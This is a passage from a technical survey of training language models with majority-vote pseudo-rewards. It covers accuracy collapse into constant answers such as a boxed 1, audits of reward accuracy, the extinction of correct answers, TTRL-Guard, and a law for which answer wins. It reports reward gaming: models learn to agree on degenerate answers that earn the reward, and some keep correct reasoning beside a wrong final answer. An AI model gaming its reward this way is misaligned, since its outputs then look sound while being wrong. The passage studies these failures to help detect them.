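Several teams have trained models on majority votes for long enough to see accuracy peak and then fall, in the worst cases until the model gave the same answer to almost every question. This didn't happen with every model or set of questions.

### Self-Rewarded Training

Shafayat and colleagues call their method Self-Rewarded Training. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generates 32 rollouts for each of 16 problems. The vote includes every rollout with a readable answer, and problems with no readable answers are dropped from that step. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which was in the training data.

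The clearest failure came on DAPO, a set of 17,398 problems taken mostly from a competition-maths website. Accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with a gold reward. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75 percent of the gold run's final performance and roughly double the untrained model's accuracy. It then fell, while the gold run kept improving slowly.

At 16 problems per step, one pass through the DAPO dataset takes about 1,087 steps, so the decline began before the model had seen every problem once. A tabular policy loses accuracy when repeated votes on the same question reinforce a wrong majority answer. If the run went through the problems in order, that can't have happened here, and training on some questions must have lowered accuracy on others through the shared parameters.

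Results on the other two training sets looked better. On the 12,000 training problems from MATH, voting matched the gold reward, and accuracy collapsed only after more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps. On 919 older AIME problems, voting did as well as the gold reward for ten passes. But those ten passes took only about 575 steps, roughly when the DAPO run peaked, so the run may have ended too early to show a collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

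As accuracy on DAPO fell, the pseudo-reward and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence both jumped. The pseudo-reward is the average majority-vote reward during training, so its rise means that the model's sampled answers agreed with one another much more often. The KL divergence measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

### What collapsed models write

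After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model responded with a few unrelated words or symbols and a boxed 1. When asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it wrote "espionage", a dash and the boxed 1. For a problem about number bases, it wrote a row of slashes and the same answer.

A model's reasoning can stay correct even after its final answers collapse into one. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows two responses that Qwen2.5-3B wrote at step 846 of training on science problems. One problem asked how to make a sucrose solution, and the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose. The other asked for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction, and the model correctly derived τ₀/k, where k sets the strength of the friction. It then gave 0 as the final answer to both.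 Every rollout gave 0, so both responses earned a reward of 1.

In these two responses, the model could still do the chemistry and the mechanics, but training had changed what it put in the answer box. A developer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was doing well.

Rahman and colleagues trained models with GRPO on 1,024 problems. They took the majority answer from 16 rollouts per problem and used eight of those rollouts for the update. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra pre-training on mathematics, was the only model whose performance didn't decline. It improved on both maths and science problems, although the appendix describes only its maths run as stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at maths while its training reward rose. On science, a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model improved at first and then collapsed after about 500 steps. The main text gives this model's size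 as 3 billion parameters and the appendix gives it as 1.5 billion, so it isn't clear whether both versions collapsed.

The choice of problems may have made these runs more fragile. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the untrained model solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. This excluded problems that the model always solved, where the majority vote would have been reliably right from the start.

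Llama's failure depended heavily on the starting model and was not a fixed property of its architecture. Rahman and colleagues took the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, trained it on another 52 billion tokens of maths text, and then fine-tuned it on 43,500 maths problems with written-out reasoning. Majority voting then produced substantial gains on held-out benchmarks, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version stayed flat or got worse. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not give this benefit.

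### Two kinds of entropy collapse

Researchers use "entropy collapse" for a collapse in either token entropy or answer entropy, although one can occur without the other.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) compared a reward for confident next-token predictions with a reward for agreement. The confidence reward collapsed token entropy to between 0.03 and 0.17 and reduced responses to templates of about 100 tokens. The agreement reward instead raised entropy and made responses longer. By the end of the extended runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on either reward alone scored 0.0 percent on GSM8K, a grade-school math benchmark.

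The rise in token entropy that Joarder and colleagues found is evidence against the prediction by Chen and colleagues in *JURY-RL* that entropy shrinks as a false consensus grows. Unlike Shafayat's team, Joarder's team used a GRPO-style method that divides by the standard deviation, as the prediction assumes. However, their agreement reward was the fraction of rollouts that share an answer, while *JURY-RL* analyses an all-or-nothing reward.

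A common response to falling token entropy is to add a bonus for uncertain next-token predictions. This bonus would not necessarily prevent collapse into one answer, because a policy could collect it by writing random words before giving the same answer to every question.

Answer entropy also needs care, because it falls in successful training as well as in collapse. Suppose a step has 16 questions with 32 rollouts each. The answer entropy for each question is zero if the model solves every question every time, and also if all 512 rollouts end in 1. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to pool the answers from all 16 questions and calculate one entropy for the batch. If the 16 correct answers are all different, the pooled entropy is 4 bits in the first case and zero in the second.

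### What delays the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid the failure on DAPO. The simplest was to stop early. They set aside 1 percent of the problems, about 174, with their correct answers and tracked accuracy on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out test, so this small set was enough to find a good stopping point. The method requires some labels, and even at its peak the model scores below one trained with the gold reward.

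In the second test, the original model voted once on every problem, and training used those labels throughout. This made training much more stable. Under fixed labels, a policy that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only on problems where the original majority was 1, so it gains little from a constant answer. The method performed about as well as Self-Rewarded Training, which suggests that the fresh votes added instability without much accuracy. This conflicts with Zuo and colleagues' argument for voting again at each step, although they trained on the test questions.

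The third test used only the easiest one-third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues ranked the problems in two ways, by how often the original model solved them, which requires labels, and by majority share, which doesn't. With either ranking, the model kept improving for three passes without collapsing and performed about as well as a model trained with the gold reward on all of DAPO. The comparison is fair because three passes through a third of the problems take about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Qwen3-14B-Base was also stable on these easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues caution that training longer could still cause a collapse.

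Easier problems may delay collapse because they leave less reward to gain from it. On the easier set, the pseudo-reward rose quickly and then stayed around 0.9. The average reward in a group is the majority share, so a policy at 0.9 could gain only another 0.1 by giving the same answer to every problem. If the average majority share on harder problems were 0.4, the policy could gain 0.6. This fits the researchers' hypothesis that models collapse sooner on harder data because agreeing is then easier than solving the problems.

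Easy problems also give better labels, because a model's majority answers are more often right on them. The experiment can't separate this difference from the weaker incentive to collapse.

### Why training on thirty test questions is different

The same method didn't collapse when Shafayat and colleagues both trained and tested on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Accuracy soon levelled off and stayed there. In the outputs, they found that for nearly every question the model had settled on a single response. These responses must have differed between questions, because accuracy remained high and one answer could hardly be right on more than one or two AIME problems.

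They conjecture that dataset size explains the difference. With 30 questions, the model quickly reaches a stable majority on each by reinforcing the reasoning that leads to it. Once every rollout agrees, the reward gives no further signal and training effectively stops. A large dataset keeps supplying new questions on which the rollouts disagree, so the reward keeps pushing the model toward agreement, and giving the same answer to every question becomes an easy way to achieve it.

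The supply of new questions can't be the whole explanation, because the science model in Rahman's experiment collapsed even though its questions were repeated. It collapsed after about 500 steps of 64 problems each, or about 31 passes through a set of 1,024. It probably matters more whether the model can reach agreement on every question before a shared habit takes over, which is much easier with 30 questions than with 1,024.

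In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with majority voting on a small set of test questions. For AIME 2024, they reported the accuracy of a single response and pass@16, the share of problems that at least one of 16 responses solves.

| Model | Single response, before (%) | Single response, after (%) | Pass@16, before (%) | Pass@16, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
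| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 3.1 | 2.3 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.9 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 | 15.6 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

For the trained Llama model, the two measures are equal, so it must have solved two of the 30 problems in all 16 attempts and none of the other 28. Before training, it had solved seven problems at least once. Voting made it consistent, but it stopped finding correct answers that it had previously found only occasionally. Qwen2.5-7B also lost some of its occasional correct answers, but its single responses became much more accurate.

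Ye and colleagues report that voting lowered Llama's average accuracy across five benchmarks from 36.9 to 35.1 percent. These figures average two measures. The accuracy of a single response rose from 27.6 to 33.2 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 4 to 16 attempts fell from 46.3 to 37.0 percent. That drop matters for anyone who plans to keep training the model, because a reward can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces.

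### Majority share under voted and gold labels

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tracked this convergence by recording the majority share and accuracy throughout training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. With votes, the majority share rose much faster and soon reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

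At the end of training, the vote-trained model scored 22.1 percent and the gold-trained model 62.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the untrained model. Yang and colleagues conclude that voting rewards consistent answers whether or not they are correct, and that this ends useful training early.

The vote-trained model finished with about three times its starting accuracy, so it did not collapse. It stopped improving, as expected when the rollouts agree on every question. The gold-trained score overstates what better votes could achieve, because that model was trained on the answers to its own test questions and could have learned some of them directly. With Qwen3-8B, the two kinds of label produced almost the same score, 33.0 and 34.1 percent.

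Early in training, rewarding correct answers can raise the majority share almost as fast as rewarding majority votes, because learning to solve problems also makes the rollouts agree. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* found this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by comparing a run trained on correct answers with one trained on votes, using the same problems at each step. On AIME 2024, most of a weak model's majorities are wrong, so the two kinds of training push it towards different answers.

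### Warning signs that need no labels

A developer without an answer key can log several quantities that changed in failed runs. They vary a lot in how much they reveal.

| Sign | In collapsed runs | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Few different final answers across a batch of questions | Fell along with accuracy | The most direct sign, if the questions should have varied answers |
| Majority share | Jumped as accuracy fell | A sudden jump is a serious warning; a high or steadily rising share is not |
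| KL divergence over the whole response | Jumped in one study and was low in another | A jump is a serious warning; a low value is no reassurance |
| KL divergence on answer tokens only | Rose sharply | Promising, but the evidence comes from one team |
| Token entropy | Rose in two studies of agreement rewards | A sharp rise is a warning; a normal value is no reassurance |
| Response length | Shrank to a few words in one study and grew in another | Weak, because healthy training changes length too |
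| Share of responses with a readable answer | Can stay high, since a collapsed model still fills the answer box | Weak |

Majority share is the easiest quantity to misread because it also rises in healthy training, when the answers are correct. It stayed near 0.9 in the stable runs on easy DAPO problems, so a fixed alarm threshold of 0.9 would have caused false alarms in those runs. In the failed DAPO run, majority share rose abruptly just as accuracy fell.

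The evidence on KL divergence conflicts. Shafayat and colleagues saw it jump, but when Ye and colleagues trained a model with majority voting for ten passes through 7,500 MATH problems, its accuracy fell to near zero while the overall KL divergence was low. They then found that the divergence had risen sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the reasoning tokens.

Averaging the divergence over the whole response can hide a change in a few tokens. If the answer takes up 5 of 500 tokens, the divergence on each of those 5 is 2, and the other tokens haven't changed, the average is only 0.02. In the DAPO failure, the responses had shrunk to a handful of strange tokens, so nearly everything in them differed from the original model's output. This probably explains at least part of the disagreement between the two studies.

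The share of responses with a readable answer can also fall without a collapse. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, it fell from 84 percent at step 8 to 75 percent at step 20, while the accuracy of the majority answer stayed flat. A decline of that size is worth investigating, but it isn't evidence of a collapse.

Counting the different answers a model gives across questions comes closest to measuring this failure. Ye and colleagues found that the number of unique final answers per batch dropped rapidly as accuracy collapsed, until the model gave the same answer to every question, batch after batch. The count is less useful for multiple-choice questions, which may have only four possible answers. It works best when compared with the original model's count on the same questions. Reading a dozen complete responses to different questions would also have revealed the boxed 1s and the constant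 0.

These signs mostly appeared at the same time as the fall in accuracy, and the studies don't establish that any of them reliably appears earlier. Saving checkpoints often would let a developer go back to one from before the jump, although choosing the best one still requires some labels. Ye and colleagues used labelled validation problems to pick the best checkpoint for each baseline that later collapsed, so the scores in their main comparison don't show the collapse.

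None of these signs would reveal a model that gives different answers to different questions but is consistently wrong on many of them. The Llama model that always solved two AIME problems and never solved the other 28 would have a high majority share and varied answers. Finding its errors requires checking the individual votes against the correct answers.

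## Audits of individual votes during training

Researchers who keep the correct answers out of the reward can still use them afterwards to check each vote. They can compare every pseudo-label with the correct answer, and every rollout's reward with the one the correct answer would have given. This can show how often training reinforces wrong solutions, which a benchmark score doesn't measure.

### Why most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

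Zuo and colleagues audited their AIME 2024 run with two measures. Label accuracy is the fraction of problems whose pseudo-label is correct. Reward accuracy is the fraction of rollouts that get the reward the answer key would have given them. When they began training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, label accuracy was 37 percent and reward accuracy was 92 percent.

The two can differ this much because a wrong pseudo-label still gives many rollouts the right reward. In the earlier example, where the correct answer is 12 and the vote selects 15, a rollout that ends in 20 gets 0, as it would with the answer key. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The untrained model's answers were so scattered that most wrong answers differed from the wrong pseudo-label. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) uses the same measure but illustrates it incorrectly, with a correct minority answer that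 gets 0 when the answer key would have given it 1.

When the vote is wrong, rollouts that gave the winning answer get 1 instead of 0 (a false positive), and those that gave the correct answer get 0 instead of 1 (a false negative). If 6 of 32 rollouts give the winning wrong answer, 2 give the correct answer and 24 are scattered over other wrong answers, the 24 rightly get 0, so 75 percent of the rewards are right. If the split is instead 12, 5 and 15, only 47 percent are right. The last row of the table is an example from *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which audits several training runs.

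| Wrong winner | Correct | Other wrong answers | Reward accuracy | Advantage of each winning rollout | Advantage of every other rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 24 | 75% | +2.08 | −0.48 |
| 12 | 5 | 15 | 47% | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 18 | 10 | 4 | 12.5% | +0.88 | −1.13 |

In all three groups, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong solution. Reward accuracy can still be high, because it counts a correct reward of 0 as much as a correct reward of 1, and most of a weak model's answers are wrong. If all 32 answers were wrong and different, reward accuracy would be 97 percent, even though the only reward of 1 would go to a wrong solution. GRPO also gives each wrongly rewarded solution the largest advantage in the group where reward accuracy is highest.

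Zuo and colleagues point out, in favour of the method, that a weaker model can receive more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes. But a reward of 0 for every rollout would be nearly as accurate, and the model would learn nothing from it. The untrained model answered correctly 12.9 percent of the time, so a constant reward of 0 would be right for about 87 percent of its rollouts.

A more useful figure is the share of positive rewards that go to correct solutions, which Zuo and colleagues don't report. Their other figures allow a rough estimate. About 12.9 percent of responses were correct, 16.6 percent gave the most common answer and 8 percent of rewards were wrong. If all three figures described the same samples, about 65 percent of the positive rewards went to correct solutions. The 12.9 percent figure comes from sampling at a lower temperature than the training used, so the true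 share may differ. Correct solutions could get most of the positive rewards even though only 37 percent of labels were right, because correct majorities tend to be larger than wrong ones.

As training went on, label accuracy rarely exceeded 50 percent, but reward accuracy stayed above 75 percent. Zuo and colleagues see this as a reliable foundation for improvement. Reward accuracy had still fallen from 92 percent, as one would expect if the model's wrong answers were becoming less scattered. In groups where the vote was wrong, about 13 percent of the rewards were wrong at the start. That share would have risen to half if label accuracy was 50 percent when reward accuracy was 75 percent.

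### Where the wrong rewards go

Shen and colleagues checked every reward in longer runs. In their most detailed audit, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 370 of the MATH-500 questions for 90 updates, with 32 questions per update and 32 rollouts per question. Reward accuracy was 94.7 percent over the first 15 updates and 94.2 percent over the last 15, so the votes did not become more reliable as the model improved. False positives made up most of the reward errors in every 15-update window, and 82 percent in the last window.

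Part of that result follows from how voting works. Rewards are wrong only when the vote is wrong, and in that case the winning answer has at least as many rollouts as the correct one. False positives must therefore make up at least half of the errors in any run that votes this way. The 82 percent figure is well above that minimum and means that, late in training, wrong winners had about four and a half times as many rollouts as the correct answers they beat.

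The imbalance was much greater in two runs with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives totals for each whole run, and its last two columns come from counts that Shen and colleagues published.

| Model and questions | Rewards checked | Reward accuracy | Positive rewards given to wrong solutions | False positives per false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 92,160 | 94.1% | 7% | 3.9 |
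| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 118,400 | 75.7% | 29% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 | 38,400 | 61.5% | 48% | 66 |

In the AMC run, nearly half of the positive rewards went to wrong solutions. Since 41 percent of the rollouts were correct, giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been right 59 percent of the time, almost as often as the vote. On the questions that the vote got wrong, there was one correct rollout for every 66 that gave the winning wrong answer, so the model rarely produced a correct solution that a better reward could have reinforced.

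*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* treats the gap between the average vote reward and the average gold reward as a sign of reward hacking. In Llama's AMC run, the vote gave an average reward of 0.79, while the answer key would have given 0.41. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the averages were 0.66 and 0.62. The gap equals the majority share minus the accuracy of a single response. A developer can track the majority share without labels, but measuring accuracy, which matters more, requires them.

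*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty on several benchmarks. A larger training set doesn't remove the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* derives a bound on the error of a model trained on voted preferences between pairs of responses. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of pairs grows, but another part, which measures how far the voted preferences are from the true ones, need not shrink.

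### Correct answers that the vote misses

An audit can also count the problems for which the model produces a correct answer but the vote selects a different one. Shen and colleagues did this by training Qwen3-1.7B on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 and comparing pass@32 with maj@32 on the same samples.

| Qwen3-1.7B on AMC 2023 | Single response correct (%) | Vote of 32 correct (%) | At least one of 32 correct (%) |
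|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 67.5 | 90.0 |
| After training on votes | 56.1 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| After training on correct answers | 64.6 | 77.5 | 92.5 |

Before training, the vote missed an available correct answer on nine problems. After training on votes, that number fell to five, but only because the model had stopped producing any correct answer in 32 attempts on five problems. The vote was right on one problem fewer than before. With correct answers as the reward, the vote was right on four more problems, and the number of problems for which the model produced at least one correct answer did not fall.

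Single responses became ten points more accurate during the same vote-based training. The vote was already right on many problems where single responses often failed, and training made them reliable there. With only 40 problems and one training run, a difference of one problem means little, but a loss of five correct answers is harder to dismiss.

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost less. After training, at least one of its 32 samples was correct on 344 of the 370 questions, and the majority vote was correct on 308 (83.2 percent), down from a peak of 84.1 percent after 30 updates. Over the same period, the accuracy of a single response rose from 65.5 to 69.6 percent.

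In the same run, a third of the model's responses had no readable answer before training, and fewer than 2 percent had none afterwards. Learning to give a readable answer must account for a good part of the rise in single-response accuracy from 21.9 to 69.6 percent. Only 11 percent of the untrained model's responses reached the length limit, so most of the unreadable answers had some other cause.

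Training on votes entrenched a wrong answer to one MATH question, which asks for the smallest integer at which √(x−1)/(x−2) is defined. The answer is 1, since x must be at least 1 and not equal to 2, but the model often answered 3. After training on votes, it answered 3 in all 32 samples. In a parallel run, a separately trained checking model overruled the vote three times and rewarded the answer 1. The model from that run answered correctly in 24 of 32 samples. Shen and colleagues chose this example for the large difference between the runs, so it isn't typical, but it shows that the correct answer was still recoverable early in training.

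### The extinction window

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems instead of total rewards. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on maths benchmarks with 64 votes per problem. For each problem, they compared the share of correct responses at the first three checkpoints with the share at the last five, and sorted the problems into six categories. The table defines the categories and gives the Llama model's results on MATH-500 with plain voting and with TTRL-Guard, their modified method.

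| Category | Correct responses early | Correct responses late | Plain voting | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable always right | 70% or more | 60% or more | 2.8% | 32.0% |
| Degraded | 50% or more | More than 20 points lower | 53.8% | 24.0% |
| Learned | Under 15% | 50% or more | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Marginal degraded | 15 to 70% | More than 15 points lower | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| Marginal stable | 15 to 70% | Any other value | 0.4% | 4.0% |
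| Always wrong | Under 15% | Under 50% | 36.4% | 35.2% |

Under plain voting, more than half of the problems were degraded and almost none were learned. The degraded share depended strongly on the model. On the same benchmark, it was 13.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8 percent for Qwen3-4B, which already solved about three quarters of the problems reliably. Across the three models and two benchmarks, Lin and colleagues count 31 degraded problems for every learned one.

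That ratio overstates the harm relative to the benefit, because the definitions make it easier for a problem to count as degraded than as learned. A fall from 75 to 50 percent correct counts as degraded, but a rise from 20 to 100 percent counts as marginal stable, because only problems that the model almost never solved at first can count as learned. The stable and degraded categories also overlap. A problem that falls from 90 to 65 percent meets the conditions for both.

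Lin and colleagues define the Correct-Answer Extinction Window as the early period in which the correct answer can still win some votes, before training suppresses it. They measured it on the problems that ended as degraded or always wrong. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer won about 58 percent of the votes on those problems at first and almost none in the last third of training. The window lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and was shorter on the harder AIME problems.

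The drop to nearly zero partly reflects how they chose the problems. Since they selected problems that ended badly, the correct answer had to be losing most votes by the end. But the selection doesn't guarantee the 58 percent at the start, which means that the vote was often right on these problems before training made it wrong.

Lin and colleagues report that problems that became degraded at any point rarely returned to being stably right, though they don't give a rate. They attribute this to the feedback described earlier, which continues until the model stops sampling the correct answer, so no vote can select it.

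The published figures for the Llama model are inconsistent, however. Lin and colleagues write that its pass@1 on MATH-500 held steady or improved slightly while 54 percent of problems deteriorated, and their results table shows it rising from 43.9 to 52.1 percent. They conclude that an average can mask damage to individual problems, but this can happen only if gains on other problems offset the losses. The degraded problems lost 63 points on average, so they averaged at most 37 percent correct afterward. Even if every other problem ended at the highest value its category allows, the model's average would be about 45 percent, below the reported 52.1 percent. The categories and the pass@1 scores must therefore come from different checkpoints, samples or definitions, and the 54 percent figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

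### Flip rate and the guard

A developer without labels can't measure accuracy directly, so Lin and colleagues proposed the flip rate as a warning sign that accuracy is about to drop. The flip rate is the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. In their runs, it rose early, while the vote was still contested, and then fell before accuracy visibly dropped. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1 percent of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3 percent after it fell.

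A falling flip rate, like a high majority share, doesn't show whether the majority answer is correct, because the majority stops changing once it settles on any answer, right or wrong.

TTRL-Guard uses the flip rate of each problem over the last five steps in three ways:

- **Smaller updates on unstable problems.** If the majority answer changed in two of the last five steps, the problem gets 80 percent of its normal weight. If one answer nevertheless holds more than 60 percent of the votes, the weight drops to 56 percent. The weight has to apply to the loss, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel any rescaling of the rewards.
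- **A small reward for strong minorities.** While a problem is unstable, an answer other than the winner earns a small positive reward if it has at least 8 votes. In the groups of 32 above, this would help the 10 correct rollouts but not the 2 or the 5. It would help a wrong minority of the same size just as much.
- **Skipped updates on settled problems.** If a problem was once contested and one answer now averages more than half of the votes, training skips it with a probability of 70 percent. At most a quarter of the problems can be skipped in one step.

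On MATH-500, the guard cut the share of degraded and marginally degraded problems for the Llama model from 60.2 to 28.0 percent, and the share of stable problems rose by nearly as much. The share of always-wrong problems barely changed, so the guard mostly preserved what the model could already do.

The gains in accuracy were more modest. Averaged over four benchmarks, single-response accuracy rose from 24.1 percent with plain voting to 29.2 percent with the guard for Llama, from 42.3 to 45.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6 to 59.7 for Qwen3-4B. The 54 percent gain on AIME 2025 reported in the abstract is a rise from 15.6 to 24.1 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, or about two and a half more problems solved out of 30. SCOPE, a rival method, did slightly better on Llama, at 29.6 percent. The scores are averages of five runs, so they are more stable than most in this field.

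Lin and colleagues say that the guard works best when the model starts at roughly 30 to 70 percent accuracy. They also warn that its settings may need tuning for each dataset. Tuning them for accuracy requires labels, which the method is meant to work without.

### A law for which answer wins

*The Race Is Decided Early!* examines whether one can predict, before training, which answer the model will settle on for a question. It counts a question as locked in when one answer reaches a probability of 95 percent. The paper studies questions whose answer is a single token, so the policy for a question is the set of probabilities of its possible answers.

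Suppose two answers lead, and each answer has its own logit. The outcome then depends on three quantities:

- **The starting gap, ζ₀.** This is the difference between the logits of the two leading answers, or ln(p₁/p₂).
- **The effective step, η.** This is the learning rate multiplied by how strongly a parameter update moves the gap.
- **The noise constant, σ̄.** This measures how much random variation in the votes pushes the gap around early in training. It depends on the group size and the probabilities of the other answers.

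The law gives the probability that the runner-up wins:

$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma}\right)$$

Φᶜ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The paper proves that the formula becomes exact as the step goes to zero. In that limit, only the two leading answers can win.

The square root comes from the balance between noise and growth in the gap. Near a tie, the vote is nearly random, so each update moves the gap up or down by chance. The gap also grows faster as it widens, so early random changes are amplified, while later ones occur when the gap is already wide. The noise constant is the sum of the variation in the votes, with early updates weighted most heavily. Chance matters less when the steps are small.

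For the simplest case, two answers and groups of eight without division by the standard deviation, σ̄ works out at about 0.49. The law then gives these chances of an upset:

| Starting probabilities | η = 0.1 | η = 0.02 | η = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% and 48% | 30% | 13% | 1% |
| 55% and 45% | 10% | 0.2% | Below 0.001% |

These are the chances that a correct answer overtakes the leader if it starts as the runner-up, or loses its lead through bad luck if it starts ahead. The outcome is uncertain only for questions that start close to a tie.

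### Testing the law on language models

In a language model, the answers' logits depend on shared parameters, and an update to one answer moves the others. As training pushes down the answers in third place and below, it drags down whichever of the two leaders is more strongly tied to them. The paper calls this effect spillover. It means that the race is no longer even when the two leaders are tied, and that a runner-up can be the likely winner. A corrected formula adds a shift B to the starting gap:

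$$P(\text{runner-up wins})\approx\Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\zeta_0+B}{\sqrt{\eta}\,\bar\sigma_K}\right)$$

Before training, researchers can calculate B and the adjusted noise constant σ̄_K from the starting logits and the kernel, a matrix of how much an update to each answer's logit changes the others.

The experiments used three models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. Training changed only a small set of added parameters. Most runs trained on one question until an answer letter reached 95 percent. Before each run, the team simulated training with the kernel fixed at its starting value and recorded the predicted probabilities.

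The table compares predictions by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. A score of zero is perfect, and always predicting 50 percent scores 0.25. The table covers only runs where the prediction was in some doubt and the two leaders were expected to stay ahead of the rest.

| Model | Simulation | Formula with spillover | Formula without spillover |
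|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.243 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.116 | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.269 |

The corrected formula did almost as well as the simulation. The simple law did badly, and for Llama it did worse than always predicting 50 percent. The simulation also beat a logistic regression that used the starting gap, the highest probability and the entropy, even though only the regression had been fitted to the outcomes. This is strong evidence that the start of training largely determines the result on these questions.

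The predictions are better at ranking questions than at giving exact probabilities. They were somewhat overconfident for the two small models and underconfident for Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper doesn't claim they are calibrated. The two-leader formula also fails when three or more letters start close together. In such runs, a third letter won between 31 and 61 percent of the time. A check before training can identify these runs, and the simulation still works well for them.

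The team continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the answer did not change for any of the 1,792 questions that had locked in. This supports the claim by Lin and colleagues that lost answers rarely return.

Training many questions together made the initial leader lose more often. In sets of 64 questions with shared parameters, it won on 68 percent, close to the 67 percent the simulation predicted. Without sharing, it would have won on 83 percent. Questions that settle early keep pushing the others towards the answers that won on the early ones. The simulation includes this effect, but the formula leaves out part of it and overestimates the leader's chance of winning as the sets grow.

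This matters for explaining the extinction window. The degraded problems in the Llama run lost 63 points on average, so their correct answers must have started with an average of at least 63 percent of the responses. If a single wrong answer held the other 37 percent, the simple law puts its chance of displacing the correct answer below 0.1 percent, even at a step of 0.1. Unlucky votes on the questions themselves could therefore hardly explain losses on half of a benchmark. If the losses are real, updates from other questions are the likelier cause.

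It is unknown how far the law extends to ordinary maths training. The experiments used one-letter answers without written reasoning, and left out GRPO's limit on each update and the penalty for drifting from a reference model. A free-form maths answer can be reached through thousands of different solutions, so its probability isn't a single number that training can adjust. Where the law applies, it predicts which answer will win, but not whether that answer is correct. A developer with a small budget for labels could use it to find the undecided questions and have them labelled before training begins.

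## Gradient measurements: why wrong votes can still help

For any single question, a majority vote can only return the answer the model already prefers, so it adds no information about which answer is correct. Yet models trained on votes often improve nearly as much as models trained on correct answers. Dylan Wilson, Chengsong Huang and Jiaxin Huang try to explain this in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, posted in October 2026.

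Wilson and colleagues first collected published results and calculated a recovery rate, the gain from voting divided by the gain from a gold reward. For the method of Shafayat and colleagues, recovery averaged 81 percent over four settings, ranging from 55 percent for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DAPO to 100 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on MATH. Test-time training recovered 110 percent, but Wilson and colleagues warn that this figure is too high because it comes from the uneven comparison with Oat-Zero described earlier.

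### How much a question's own gradient matters

Their explanation is that a language model learns most of what it does on one question from the updates for other questions. To test this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they took a small step along one question's gradient, then a step of the same size along another question's gradient, and measured how far each moved the model's output on the first question. The question's own gradient moved the output only 1.7 to 1.9 times as far as the other question's gradient did. In a tabular policy, the other question's gradient would not move it at all.

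In a batch of 64 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for 0.38 percent of the change in its output for this model, 0.18 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.83 percent for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In a batch of eight, the figures were 9.8, 3.4 and 29.7 percent.

These percentages understate a question's own influence because the measure grows with the square of the movement. When the step was ten times smaller, the measured change was about a hundred times smaller. A share of 0.38 percent therefore corresponds to about 6 percent of the movement. That is still small, so a wrong vote on one question has little effect unless wrong votes on other questions push the same way.

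### Shrinkage and misdirection

Let G_gold be the sum of the gradients for a batch under the gold reward, and G_mv the sum under the majority vote. Wilson and colleagues split the vote's update into a part along the gold update and a part at right angles to it:

$$G_{\text{mv}}=(1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\lVert E_\perp\rVert}{\lVert G_{\text{gold}}\rVert}$$

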